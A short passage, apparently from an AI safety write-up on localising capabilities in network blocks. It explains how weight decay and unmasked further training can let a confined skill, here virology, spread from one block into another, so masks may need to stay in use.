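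Weight decay could also weaken the boundary, since it penalises two weights of ½ less than a single weight of 1. In the two-block example, further training on virology with weight decay and no masks would slowly move half of R's virology skill into K. The matrix model similarly became tangled again once its goals stopped alternating. A developer who wants to keep a value in one part may have to keep using the masks and the labels they depend on in every later round of training.
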